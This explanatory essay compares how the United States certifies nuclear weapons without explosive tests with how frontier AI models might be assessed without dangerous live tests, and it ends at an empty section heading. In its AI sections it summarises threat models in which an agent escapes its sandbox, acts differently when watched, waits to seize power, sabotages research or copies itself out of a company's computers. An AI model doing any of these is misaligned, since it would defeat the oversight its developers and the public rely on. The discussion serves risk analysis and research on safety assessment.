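# Assessing dangerous technologies without testing them: nuclear weapons and AI

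## How the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons

Engineers mostly learn whether a machine works by running it. A live test is a trial of the complete system under conditions in which it could do the harm in question, such as flying a new aircraft or exploding a nuclear bomb. For a few technologies, the test itself could do more harm than anyone is prepared to accept, so the people responsible rely on computational assessment, which means judging the system by calculation, simulation and partial measurement. Some of those measurements are proxies, which are safe to take and are treated as signs of something dangerous to measure. No single result of this kind settles whether the whole system is fit for use, so experienced people have to use expert judgement, weighing the results together and deciding how much confidence they deserve.

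Nuclear weapons are the longest-running case of assessing a dangerous technology without testing it. The United States conducted its last nuclear explosion, a test named Divider, on 23 September 1992 (Martz 2014), and has kept its arsenal in service ever since. Developers of the most capable AI models now have a similar problem, because they can't let a model attack a hospital's computers to find out whether it could disable them.

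### What an American nuclear test was

*United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the Department of Energy's official list, includes 1,026 American tests between July 1945 and September 1992 and 28 joint tests with Britain, for a total of 1,054. The total excludes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki but includes detonations with little or no nuclear yield (the energy an explosion releases). Of the 1,054 tests, 839 took place underground, 210 in the atmosphere and five underwater.

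Some sources give a lower figure, 1,030, which comes from the 1994 edition of the same list. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, later editions moved 24 joint tests into the American total. The two breakdowns match if those 24 are the underground joint tests and the older figure already included the four joint tests on the surface.

Even these explosions were live tests only in a loose sense. George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design American warheads, writes in a technical paper (Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*) that, with very few exceptions, designers never tested a stockpiled weapon in anything resembling the way the military meant to use it. They could infer the yield and some other gross features, but warheads are so opaque that little information about the interior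 reaches outside instruments, and designers seldom learned from a test why the weapon had behaved as it did. A former chief scientist of the government's warhead agency adds, in NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, that the laboratories usually designed tests to succeed and did not use them to look for the limits of a weapon's performance.

Both of these authors defend the present policy and have some reason to play down what tests could do. But a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached much the same view early in George W. Bush's presidency. The panel wrote in *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* that most tests served the development of new designs, and that only a small fraction of the designs the laboratories exploded were identical to those that entered service. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories also exploded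 one stockpile weapon a year. Nearly all of these weapons were new from the production line, so the results had no bearing on ageing, and there were far too few for statistical conclusions.

Designers nevertheless cared a great deal about tests. Miller told Air Force Magazine (2000) that his laboratory had promoted people, including him, based on their ability to conduct successful tests.

### Why the testing stopped

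Fallout was the first reason to stop testing. The Arms Control Association counts 528 atmospheric tests worldwide, which spread radioactive material. According to the Department of Energy's list, radioactivity from every test at the Nevada site before September 1961 was detected off-site, except where the list notes otherwise. The physicians' campaign group IPPNW writes that protests over the effects on health and the environment led to the 1963 treaty, which banned tests above ground, underwater and in space (*30 years later*, 2026).

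The 1963 treaty moved American tests underground but did not end them. The United States conducted 56 in 1968 alone. The rock contained most of the radioactivity, though some tests released it into the air. An earlier attempt to stop all testing had failed. President Eisenhower announced a moratorium that took effect on 31 October 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would not test either. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began the largest series of tests any country had ever conducted, and the United States resumed testing that same month.

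The second halt came as the Cold War ended. In autumn 1992 Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which suspended testing for nine months and limited the number and purpose of later tests. President George H. W. Bush signed it. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993 and again in March 1994. On 11 August 1995 he announced that he would negotiate a "true zero-yield" ban (reprinted in Department of Energy, 2017). According to Miller, this ban would prohibit even the experiments that American laboratories conducted during the 1958–61 moratorium, which released no more nuclear energy than four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

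The National Academies panel attributed the decisions to non-proliferation, the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and fallout had little to do with them by this time. The panel added that the decisions were easier because there was no military need for new designs. A general ban makes it harder to develop a weapon in secret. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, argued in AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) that any state that wanted a weapon would need to test it, and that the treaty's monitoring stations would detect the test.

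A ban also suits the United States, which carried out about half of the world's roughly 2,050 tests, while China carried out 45. According to the experts cited in *Experts* (Losey, 2025), other countries would follow if the United States resumed testing, and they would get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. So the danger of one more American test was by then mostly political, since the laboratories could contain an explosion fairly well in a deep shaft in the Nevada desert.

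The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and Clinton signed it two weeks later. The Senate considered it in October 1999 and withheld its consent, so the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) quotes a letter in which Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch told senators that nobody had made the scientific case for maintaining the arsenal over the long term without tests.

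The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. As of September 2026, nine of those ratifications were missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed the treaty. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the other five countries (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States) have gone no further than signing.

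The Department of Energy's list describes the treaty as not legally binding on the United States because the country has not ratified it. The National Academies panel took the stricter view that the signature bars American tests until a president formally announces that the country does not intend to ratify. It is unclear how much of that obligation remains, because the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, as Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* notes. In practice, policy keeps the United States from testing. Late in 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but the underground blast that the National Nuclear Security Administration announced on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosive and was meant to improve detection of other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)).

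### A calculated risk

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1994 set up the stockpile stewardship programme, which maintains and assesses American nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions. Victor Reis, who took charge of the Energy Department's weapons work in August 1993, had to invent it. He recalled in an interview (Spivey (2020), in *The architect of stockpile stewardship*) that he asked the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) each to send a senior weapon designer and a senior scientist to a private meeting, and told them that they would probably build no more new weapons and do no more testing. Experiments and computer simulation would have to replace testing, and the computers needed for this did not yet exist. Reis and colleagues put the cost at four to five billion dollars a year for ten years, about what the testing programme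 had cost.

Pentagon officials were unconvinced, and pointed out that they always tested aircraft before flying them. Reis suggested that General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ask the laboratory directors in person whether they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Shalikashvili did, and said that someone should ask again every year as the weapons aged.

Miller writes that the directors acknowledged the approach was a calculated risk with no guarantee of success, and that they asked for safeguards in return, including a rigorous annual assessment. Miller himself told a congressional panel in March 1992 that the country was not ready for significantly tighter limits on testing, though he now thinks that it does not need tests. His present confidence is that of an insider, since he helped to create the programme and later ran a laboratory that depends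 on it, but he was also an insider when he expressed doubt in 1992.

In outline, the programme has these parts:

- Simulation codes, computer programs that solve the equations for a physical process, calculate how a warhead would perform, and physicists compare their output with the records of past explosions.
- Partial experiments reproduce pieces of the process, among them subcritical experiments, which compress real plutonium but never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction.
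- For each critical step, analysts estimate the margin, which is the distance between the best estimate of a quantity and its threshold (the value at which the verdict changes), and compare it with the uncertainty.
- Inspectors withdraw weapons from the stockpile and examine their parts for defects and signs of ageing.
- In the yearly certification, the three laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command each report to the president, through the secretaries of energy and defence, on the health of the weapons and on whether the country needs a nuclear test to be sure of them.

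### Where the AI case starts from

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer starts with a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, and has computers adjust them until the network can predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Further training rewards the behaviour the developer wants, such as following instructions, solving programming problems and declining certain requests. Nobody programs the resulting abilities line by line, so the developer has to find out what they are after training.

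An AI developer assesses a model with evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Some are just sets of questions. Others give the model tools, such as a computer, and a task of many steps, which makes it an AI agent. Testers run the agent in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep it away from real systems. Good testers also work on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance, because a badly posed task can make a strong model look weak. The developer then decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. It usually offers the model as a service on computers it controls, where it can monitor use and withdraw access. Some developers publish the model as a file that anyone can download, and they cannot recall it afterward.

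A live test of such systems may be directly dangerous. To learn for certain whether an agent can break into a company's network and wreck it, somebody would have to set it on a real company, and the test itself would cause damage, however other governments reacted. Containment is also different, because a warhead in a test shaft does nothing until someone fires it, while an agent in a sandbox is active throughout the evaluation and may get out through any gap simply by working on its task. The United States has been able to put off its live test for 34 years because it has not used the weapons. A developer that releases a model starts something close to a live test on the first day, involving its customers and everyone they deal with.

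Most work on the American stockpile is meant to establish whether a weapon will work when the president wants it to, while people assessing AI try to establish whether a system will refrain from doing harm or, failing that, whether it lacks the ability. Warhead assessors therefore worry that a weapon will do less than calculated, while AI assessors worry that a model will do more than the evaluations found. Evidence about AI also builds up differently, because a single successful break-in shows that an agent has the ability, while a hundred failures may only show that the testers prompted it badly.

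Nuclear weapons must also be safe from accidents, and engineers assess this largely by separate methods. According to the National Academies panel, the chance of an accidental firing in normal conditions must be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. If an accident sets off the conventional explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Engineers rely on calculation and past nuclear tests to judge whether a warhead meets the second requirement. Meeting the first depends entirely on the electrical system, which they can remove and test as often as they like without a nuclear explosion. An AI model has no equivalent part, because the same network produces both useful and harmful answers. Developers can put filters around the model, but nobody can yet isolate the part that refuses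 requests and test it separately.

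## The argument for forgoing a dangerous test

The argument for leaving out a live test has four premises:

1. The test may cause a loss that nobody can undo.
2. The question that the test would settle splits into smaller questions, which people can answer without it.
3. People can put a limit on how wrong those answers, taken together, might be.
4. Within that limit, relying on the substitute costs less than testing.

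If money can make up for the damage, it is usually better to run the test and pay, as car makers do when they crash cars into walls. If the question can't be split into parts that can be answered separately, or nobody can limit the substitute's error, the substitute is a guess, and relying on it only postpones the danger until the system enters service. The argument also leaves out the option of neither testing the system nor using it. Stockpile stewardship is based on the assumption that the United States will keep its weapons, but much of the disagreement about AI is over this option.

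### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has built a system that has a 5% chance of being dangerous. In use, a safe system yields a benefit of 40 and a dangerous one causes a loss of 1,000. A live test always reveals whether the system is dangerous, but if it is, the test has probability q of causing the full loss. The developer could instead use a combination of calculation and partial measurement, which correctly identifies 90% of dangerous systems and 95% of safe ones.

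With the live test, the developer puts only safe systems into service, gaining 0.95 × 40 = 38 on average, and loses an average of 0.05 × 1,000 × q = 50q during testing. With the substitute, the developer gains 0.95 × 0.95 × 40 = 36.1 on average from safe systems and loses 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 5 from dangerous systems that the substitute fails to detect, for a net gain of 31.1. The substitute is therefore better when q exceeds about 14%. If it detects only half of the dangerous systems, the net gain falls to 11.1, and the substitute is better only when q exceeds about 54%.

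| Choice | Average result |
| --- | --- |
| Use the system with no test at all | −12 |
| Abandon the system | 0 |
| Live test | 38 − 50q |
| Substitute that catches 90% | 31.1 |
| Substitute that catches 50% | 11.1 |

A dangerous system does its damage either during the live test or after the substitute has missed it. The break-even value of q is therefore the substitute's miss rate plus 3.8 percentage points, which account for the safe systems that the substitute wrongly rejects. A developer who thinks the substitute is equally likely to catch 90% or 50% of dangerous systems can use the average, 70%, which gives a break-even value of about 34%.

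High stakes are a good reason to avoid a live test, but they are also a reason to distrust the substitute. Suppose instead that a dangerous system causes a loss of 1,000,000. A developer using the substitute that catches 90% then loses 5,000 on average, for a gain of 36, and the live test is worth running only if q is below about 1 in 1,300. If q is higher, the developer does best to abandon the system. In this example, the substitute stops being worth using once the possible loss passes about 7,200.

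By the 1980s, q was small for physical harm from an American underground nuclear test, but it is close to 1 for harm to a company whose network an AI agent attacks in a live test.

### What a run of clean tests proves

The example flatters the live test by assuming that one trial settles the matter. Many systems fail only some of the time. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, set this chance to 5%:

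(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

A hundred clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. Ten are consistent with a rate as high as 26% (the shortcut gives 30%, because it is less accurate when n is small), and a single clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95%. Even if the ten or so stockpile weapons that the American laboratories exploded in their last decade of testing had all been of one design and worked perfectly, the record by itself would have been consistent with a quarter of such weapons failing. To demonstrate the one-in-a-million limit for accidents by trial alone, the laboratories would have needed three million clean trials.

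The philosopher Huw Price proposes an even stricter standard for AI that could threaten the human species. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he starts from commercial aviation, which he reckons has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. Demonstrating that an AI meets this limit would take 30 million trials without a failure, and the first failure would end the series.

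All this assumes that the trials resemble real use, which nuclear tests seldom did. In practice, people trust bridges and aircraft after far fewer trials than the formula requires because engineers understand why these structures hold together, and any substitute for testing depends on that kind of understanding.

The 3/n bound also applies to any method used in place of the test. To be 95% confident that a method catches at least nine dangerous systems in ten, assessors would need to run it on about 30 systems they already knew to be dangerous, and catch every one. American weapons scientists can at least compare their codes with records of past explosions, while AI assessors have far fewer known cases to check their methods against.

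### Errors in the argument itself

People can calculate probabilities much smaller than any they could confirm by testing. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The obvious worry is that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be greater than the calculated probability of disaster.

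Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked this out formally (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*). Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the computed figure. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw, and get a total of just over one in a million. In either case the computed figure hardly affects the total risk, so a better calculation that lowered it to one in a trillion would be wasted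 effort.

Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract medical papers as a rough guide to whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is reasonable. The raw rate is about 6 in 100,000, but according to one statistical analysis, it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This evidence is weak because medicine may be more error-prone than physics, but many flawed papers are also never retracted.

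Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that it would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. Their argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk they had calculated.

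The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if most planets had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger. Still, the experts had missed it in an argument they were relying on to rule out the destruction of the planet.

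When the computed risk is close to zero, uncertainty about the argument behind it raises the risk, because almost any alternative figure is higher. For middling probabilities, uncertainty could just as well lower it. A serious objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that where there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel.

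Adding a second argument that does not depend on the first reduces the chance that both are wrong. The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider did this. They first argued that any the collider produced would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, in which case natural ones would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues admired this approach but did not think it was enough. If people were willing to accept an expected 1,000 deaths, and the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a number that low.

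So the third premise holds only down to a certain level. Assessors can limit the error of a substitute, but not to much less than the chance that their own reasoning is unsound, multiplied by the risk if it is. This matters for risks calculated to be tiny, but correcting for it might raise a 10% risk only to 10.001%. Nobody has credibly calculated the risk from a frontier model to be one in a billion, so AI assessors mostly have more basic problems.

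### Setting fire to the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider whether testing it might destroy the world. The explosion would heat the surrounding air enormously. If nitrogen nuclei in the air began to fuse and released enough energy to heat the air next to them, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The historian Alex Wellerstein recounts on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, worried about this for a time, and that several colleagues produced persuasive reasons why it could not happen. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already knew it was impossible by the time Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945.

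The calculation people usually cite comes from a Los Alamos National Laboratory report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after Trinity. Wellerstein thinks the wartime reasoning was probably similar, but it isn't clear that it was the same.

A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it, so the three physicists examined the gain and the loss separately. The gain comes from nitrogen nuclei fusing with each other. The main loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. Their most pessimistic assumption was that nuclei react whenever they touch.

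Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, troubled them because it fell to low single figures at the highest temperatures they considered. But heating enough air to such temperatures would take bombs far bigger than any then planned. In a fireball that large, the escaping radiation would also take still more energy from the electrons and so quench the reaction.

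This is about as good as a substitute for testing gets, because the question could be divided into clear parts and the authors erred in the same direction wherever they were unsure. Yet they ended by noting a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". They were worried that the argument itself might be unsound. Ord and colleagues write the probability of this as P(not A).

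Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions about Trinity had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein suspects that Teller overstated the earlier doubt to make the hydrogen bomb look safer. The Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman objected in 1946 to an underwater test, arguing that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He mostly feared a public backlash against science if people found out how weak the reasoning was, and did not really expect the oceans to explode.

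In 1979 two Livermore scientists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain. Their work confirmed, more than thirty years later, that the physicists of 1945 had been right.

The Trinity physicists used their calculation to permit a live test, while stockpile stewards use theirs to avoid one. But the Trinity physicists also had to rely on calculation to assess the worst outcome, igniting the atmosphere, because they could not test for it without risking it. Even a programme that tests freely must therefore use calculation to rule out the worst catastrophe.

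### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Bravo, a hydrogen device and the first shot of the Castle series, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected a yield of six megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues give the predicted range as four to eight megatons.

The usual explanation concerns the fusion fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Only about 40% of the lithium was the light isotope, lithium-6. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers neglected the contribution of the rest, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also cites an unexpectedly large contribution from this fuel. But the National Security Archive notes that exactly how the scientists went wrong is still classified, so the lithium-7 account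 is likely but unconfirmed.

Fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached inhabited atolls within hours. It was the only American nuclear test to cause immediate harm to civilians, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, according to *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Some islands remained uninhabitable for years. The fallout also hit the 23-man crew of a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. The Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. One of the fishermen died that September of a liver disease that the radiation may have aggravated.

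The harm came partly from the unexpected yield and partly from how the scientists set up the test to collect data. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that dropping the device from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, but the scientists would have lost most of their measurements. They placed it on a reef instead, where instruments could measure the explosion up close, and the blast threw up huge amounts of contaminated coral.

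Bravo provides evidence against both sides of the argument. It shows that a live test can do irreparable damage and, if the lithium-7 account is right, how a substitute for testing can fail. The atmosphere calculation exaggerated every danger it considered, but that works only if no danger is left out. On the lithium-7 account, Bravo's designers had omitted a reaction, and caution about the reactions they did include could not make up for it. The test exposed the mistake within seconds, and without it the United States would have designed its hydrogen bombs around a wrong figure.

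In the same series, the test force twice decided to forgo a dangerous test. Bravo's success made another design obsolete, so the force's two senior scientists, Alvin Graves and William Ogle, cancelled its shot even though the device was already assembled on site. Graves explained that it might have been the largest American explosion ever and that there was no longer enough reason to set it off. Later, the result of a different shot showed that another device would not work as intended, and the test force cancelled that device's test too. In both cases, other live tests had already provided enough information to decide against the shot.

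### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, argue that no survivable test can settle whether such a system is safe. They explain why in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers have to make an AI safe before it is powerful enough to kill them, and it has to stay safe once it is that powerful. Any test that people are sure to survive must take place while the AI has no realistic chance of taking over, so it cannot settle whether the AI will be safe once it has one.

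They compare it to choosing a dictator. You could make a colleague named Bob mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you learn little about what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider several ways around this. Developers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it has a chance to take over, and train it not to take the chance. They answer that an AI weak enough to be fooled differs from one that sees a real opportunity and understands it in detail. Developers could instead study an AI's internal workings and predict from them what it would do. That requires a theory of how the AI thinks, and the first real test of the theory would come when a failure is fatal. By then the AI may also have changed a great deal or built successors unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't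 think it helps to have several superintelligent AIs police one another, since that scheme has to work the first time too.

Their example of a well-tested theory that fails outside its range is Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but fails at speeds near that of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's laws could not explain. A regulator who refused to approve a near-light-speed mission because of Mercury's orbit would have been right, even though the decision would have seemed absurd at the time.

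One possible reply is that the change may be gradual. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can learn from failures while these are still survivable. In 2026, for example, agents under evaluation broke into real companies' systems without causing a catastrophe. This reply seems right for harms that can be small or large. It is less convincing for a deliberate takeover, because an AI that expected to fail would have reason to wait, and developers might never see small failures they could learn from.

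Another reply is that the real use of an American warhead would also differ from nearly every test, but the physics inside a warhead is the same wherever it explodes, and a warhead cannot behave differently because it is being watched, as an AI might. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with a solid theory of what they are building sometimes succeed at the first attempt in conditions they could not reproduce beforehand, as with some space probes. They think that AI researchers have no such theory. The disagreement therefore depends on how well people understand AI, or could soon understand it, and on present evidence they understand it much less well than physicists understood fission in 1945.

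The objection is also limited to AI that could overpower humanity and might want to, so it has less force for a model that is merely good at writing malicious code. Where it applies, it counts against live tests as much as against substitutes. That is why *If Anyone Builds It* recommends not building the system, an option the four premises leave out.

### Danger before release

It is clear when a warhead test begins, but a dangerous AI experiment may begin earlier than most developers' procedures assume. Many company policies concentrate on testing a finished model before its public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in January 2025, argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Someone may steal the model as soon as it exists, or employees may misuse it in secret. An agent with unintended goals might sabotage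 research or copy itself out of the company's computers during internal use, or possibly even during training.

METR adds that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public to end misuse by customers, but once it has trained the model, somebody can steal the file, even if nobody uses the model again. This affects the argument's first premise, because if training can already cause an irreversible loss, even a safe test of the finished model comes after the risky step.

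METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before a model goes into wide internal use. It also wants them to forecast the abilities of models they have not yet trained, and to avoid building any that their safeguards cannot handle. It still considers testing before release probably necessary, though not sufficient. But forecasting is a more demanding substitute, because the forecaster has no system to measure. The physicists who did the atmosphere calculation were in a similar position, except that they knew which equations to solve.

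### Who has to prove what

When neither side can settle the question, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. In the invented example, the developer breaks even on using a system when its chance of being dangerous is 40 in 1,040, or about 3.8%. The system starts at 5%, so without further evidence the developer should not use it. If it passes the substitute test that catches 90% of dangerous systems, the chance falls to about 0.55%, which is below the break-even point. But if the loss from using a dangerous system were 1,000,000, the chance would have to be below 1 in 25,000, and 0.55% would be far too high.

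Price makes the same point without numbers. He argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously, and the stronger the case needed to dismiss it. He compares this with criminal trials, where the prosecution carries the burden of proof because a wrongful conviction does so much harm.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets argued for hours that it was too cold to fly safely. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while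 the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

The standard objection is that if a large enough disaster outweighs any improbability, anyone can block anything by describing one. Price concedes the point and says that in practice we have to judge the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, because many leading researchers give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. That seems right, though those probabilities are expert judgements with little data behind them.

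Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI, wants to write this burden into law. In a paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit (current version in *Taking control*, Miotti 2025), he proposes "gating critical experiments". Anyone who wants to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first have to give inspectors evidence that it will be safe. He contrasts this with the companies' own policies, under which development continues until somebody finds a dangerous ability. He cites nuclear regulators as a precedent. They set a numerical limit on the added cancer risk to people living near a reactor and require the operator to show that the plant stays within it.

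Miotti's examples of acceptable evidence include a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and proof that getting around its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But he admits that these are only illustrations and that AI experts do not know how to show that a system is safe. Nuclear regulators have a list of ways a reactor can fail, and can ask the operator to go through it. Until someone can write such a list for frontier models, his rule would effectively ban training above the threshold. Miotti would probably accept that, since he also proposes an outright ban on the largest models outside a single international laboratory. People who expect great benefits from those models would object, and would want to know what evidence could satisfy the inspectors.

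## Simulation codes checked against past nuclear explosions

American weapons scientists trust a simulation code to predict how an aged or altered warhead would perform only if the code reproduces the records of past nuclear explosions.

Before 1992 the laboratories designed a weapon, exploded it and corrected the design. To do without the explosions, Department of Energy scientists divided the operation of a weapon into a sequence of steps, studied each one by calculation and experiment, and combined them in large codes that simulate the whole weapon. The outline of the sequence is public. Chemical explosive compresses a plutonium core, called the pit, which then fissions. This first stage, the primary, gives off X-rays. A surrounding case traps them, and their energy sets off a second stage, the secondary, in which fusion takes place. To illustrate why this is hard to simulate, the National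 Academies point out that a kilogram of plutonium, if all of it fissioned, would release about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT.

### From equations to a prediction

A code starts from equations for how matter moves and heats up and how neutrons and radiation pass through it. No computer can solve these equations exactly for a warhead, so the code divides space into small cells and time into short steps, and calculates approximate values for each cell at each step. In 2013, the National Academies described a Livermore simulation of X-rays flowing through material of changing density. It had more than 275 million unknowns and took 30,000 steps to cover 12 billionths of a second. A typical Livermore weapon code had up to a million lines of its own and used shared libraries containing about three million more.

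The equations need data about materials, such as how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus, how a metal's pressure depends on its density and temperature (its equation of state), and how opaque hot matter is to X-rays. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012) lists these and past test results as the fundamental data in its slides on the method.

Physicists use adjustable parameters, called knobs, in simulation codes to represent processes they do not understand well enough to calculate. A National Research Council committee reviewed the codes in 2009. According to *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of its report, the laboratories used four knobs to stand in for phenomena whose details are classified. Designers calibrated the knobs so that the code's output matched important features of underground tests and of experiments on similar devices. The committee called the four knobs together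 the largest gap in the scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

Scientists then validate the code by comparing its output with observations they did not use to set its adjustable parameters. In one current approach, they calibrate a code on non-nuclear experiments and accept it only if it also agrees with the decades-old nuclear test data for the device they are assessing. They can then change the inputs to describe the weapon as it is now, with its aged explosive or replaced parts, and calculate whether it would still work.

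Scientists also have to verify that a code solves its equations correctly. A programmer may have made a mistake, or the cells may be too large. To check the cell size, scientists usually repeat the calculation with smaller and smaller cells until the answer stops changing. Only validation can show whether the code uses the right equations.

### A wrong code that passes its checks

An invented example shows how far validation can be trusted. Suppose a device's output y depends on a design variable x as y = x². Physicists who do not know this write a code that calculates y = ax + b, where a and b are knobs. They have records of three tests, at x = 9, 10 and 11. They use the first and last to set the knobs, which gives a = 20 and b = −99, and keep the middle one for validation.

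| x | True output | Code's output | Error | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 81 | 81 | 0 | calibration |
| 10 | 100 | 101 | +1% | validation |
| 11 | 121 | 121 | 0 | calibration |
| 12 | 144 | 141 | −2% | prediction |
| 15 | 225 | 201 | −11% | prediction |
| 20 | 400 | 301 | −25% | prediction |

The code solves its equation perfectly and predicts the result of the test that the physicists held back to within 1%, even though the equation is wrong. The prediction was close because x = 10 lies between the two calibration points, so the code only had to interpolate. Beyond x = 11 it has to extrapolate, and the error grows as x increases. The physicists could not tell from their three records how fast it would grow.

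A fourth test at x = 15 would expose the error. The physicists might then adjust a and b again, since a = 26 and b = −165 would match the tests at x = 11 and x = 15 exactly. The code would again agree with the nearest data, but nobody would have learned what was wrong with it. The only clue would be that different tests needed different settings. According to Miller, the former Livermore director, tests often needed different settings in the testing era, even within one family of designs.

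### The archive as data

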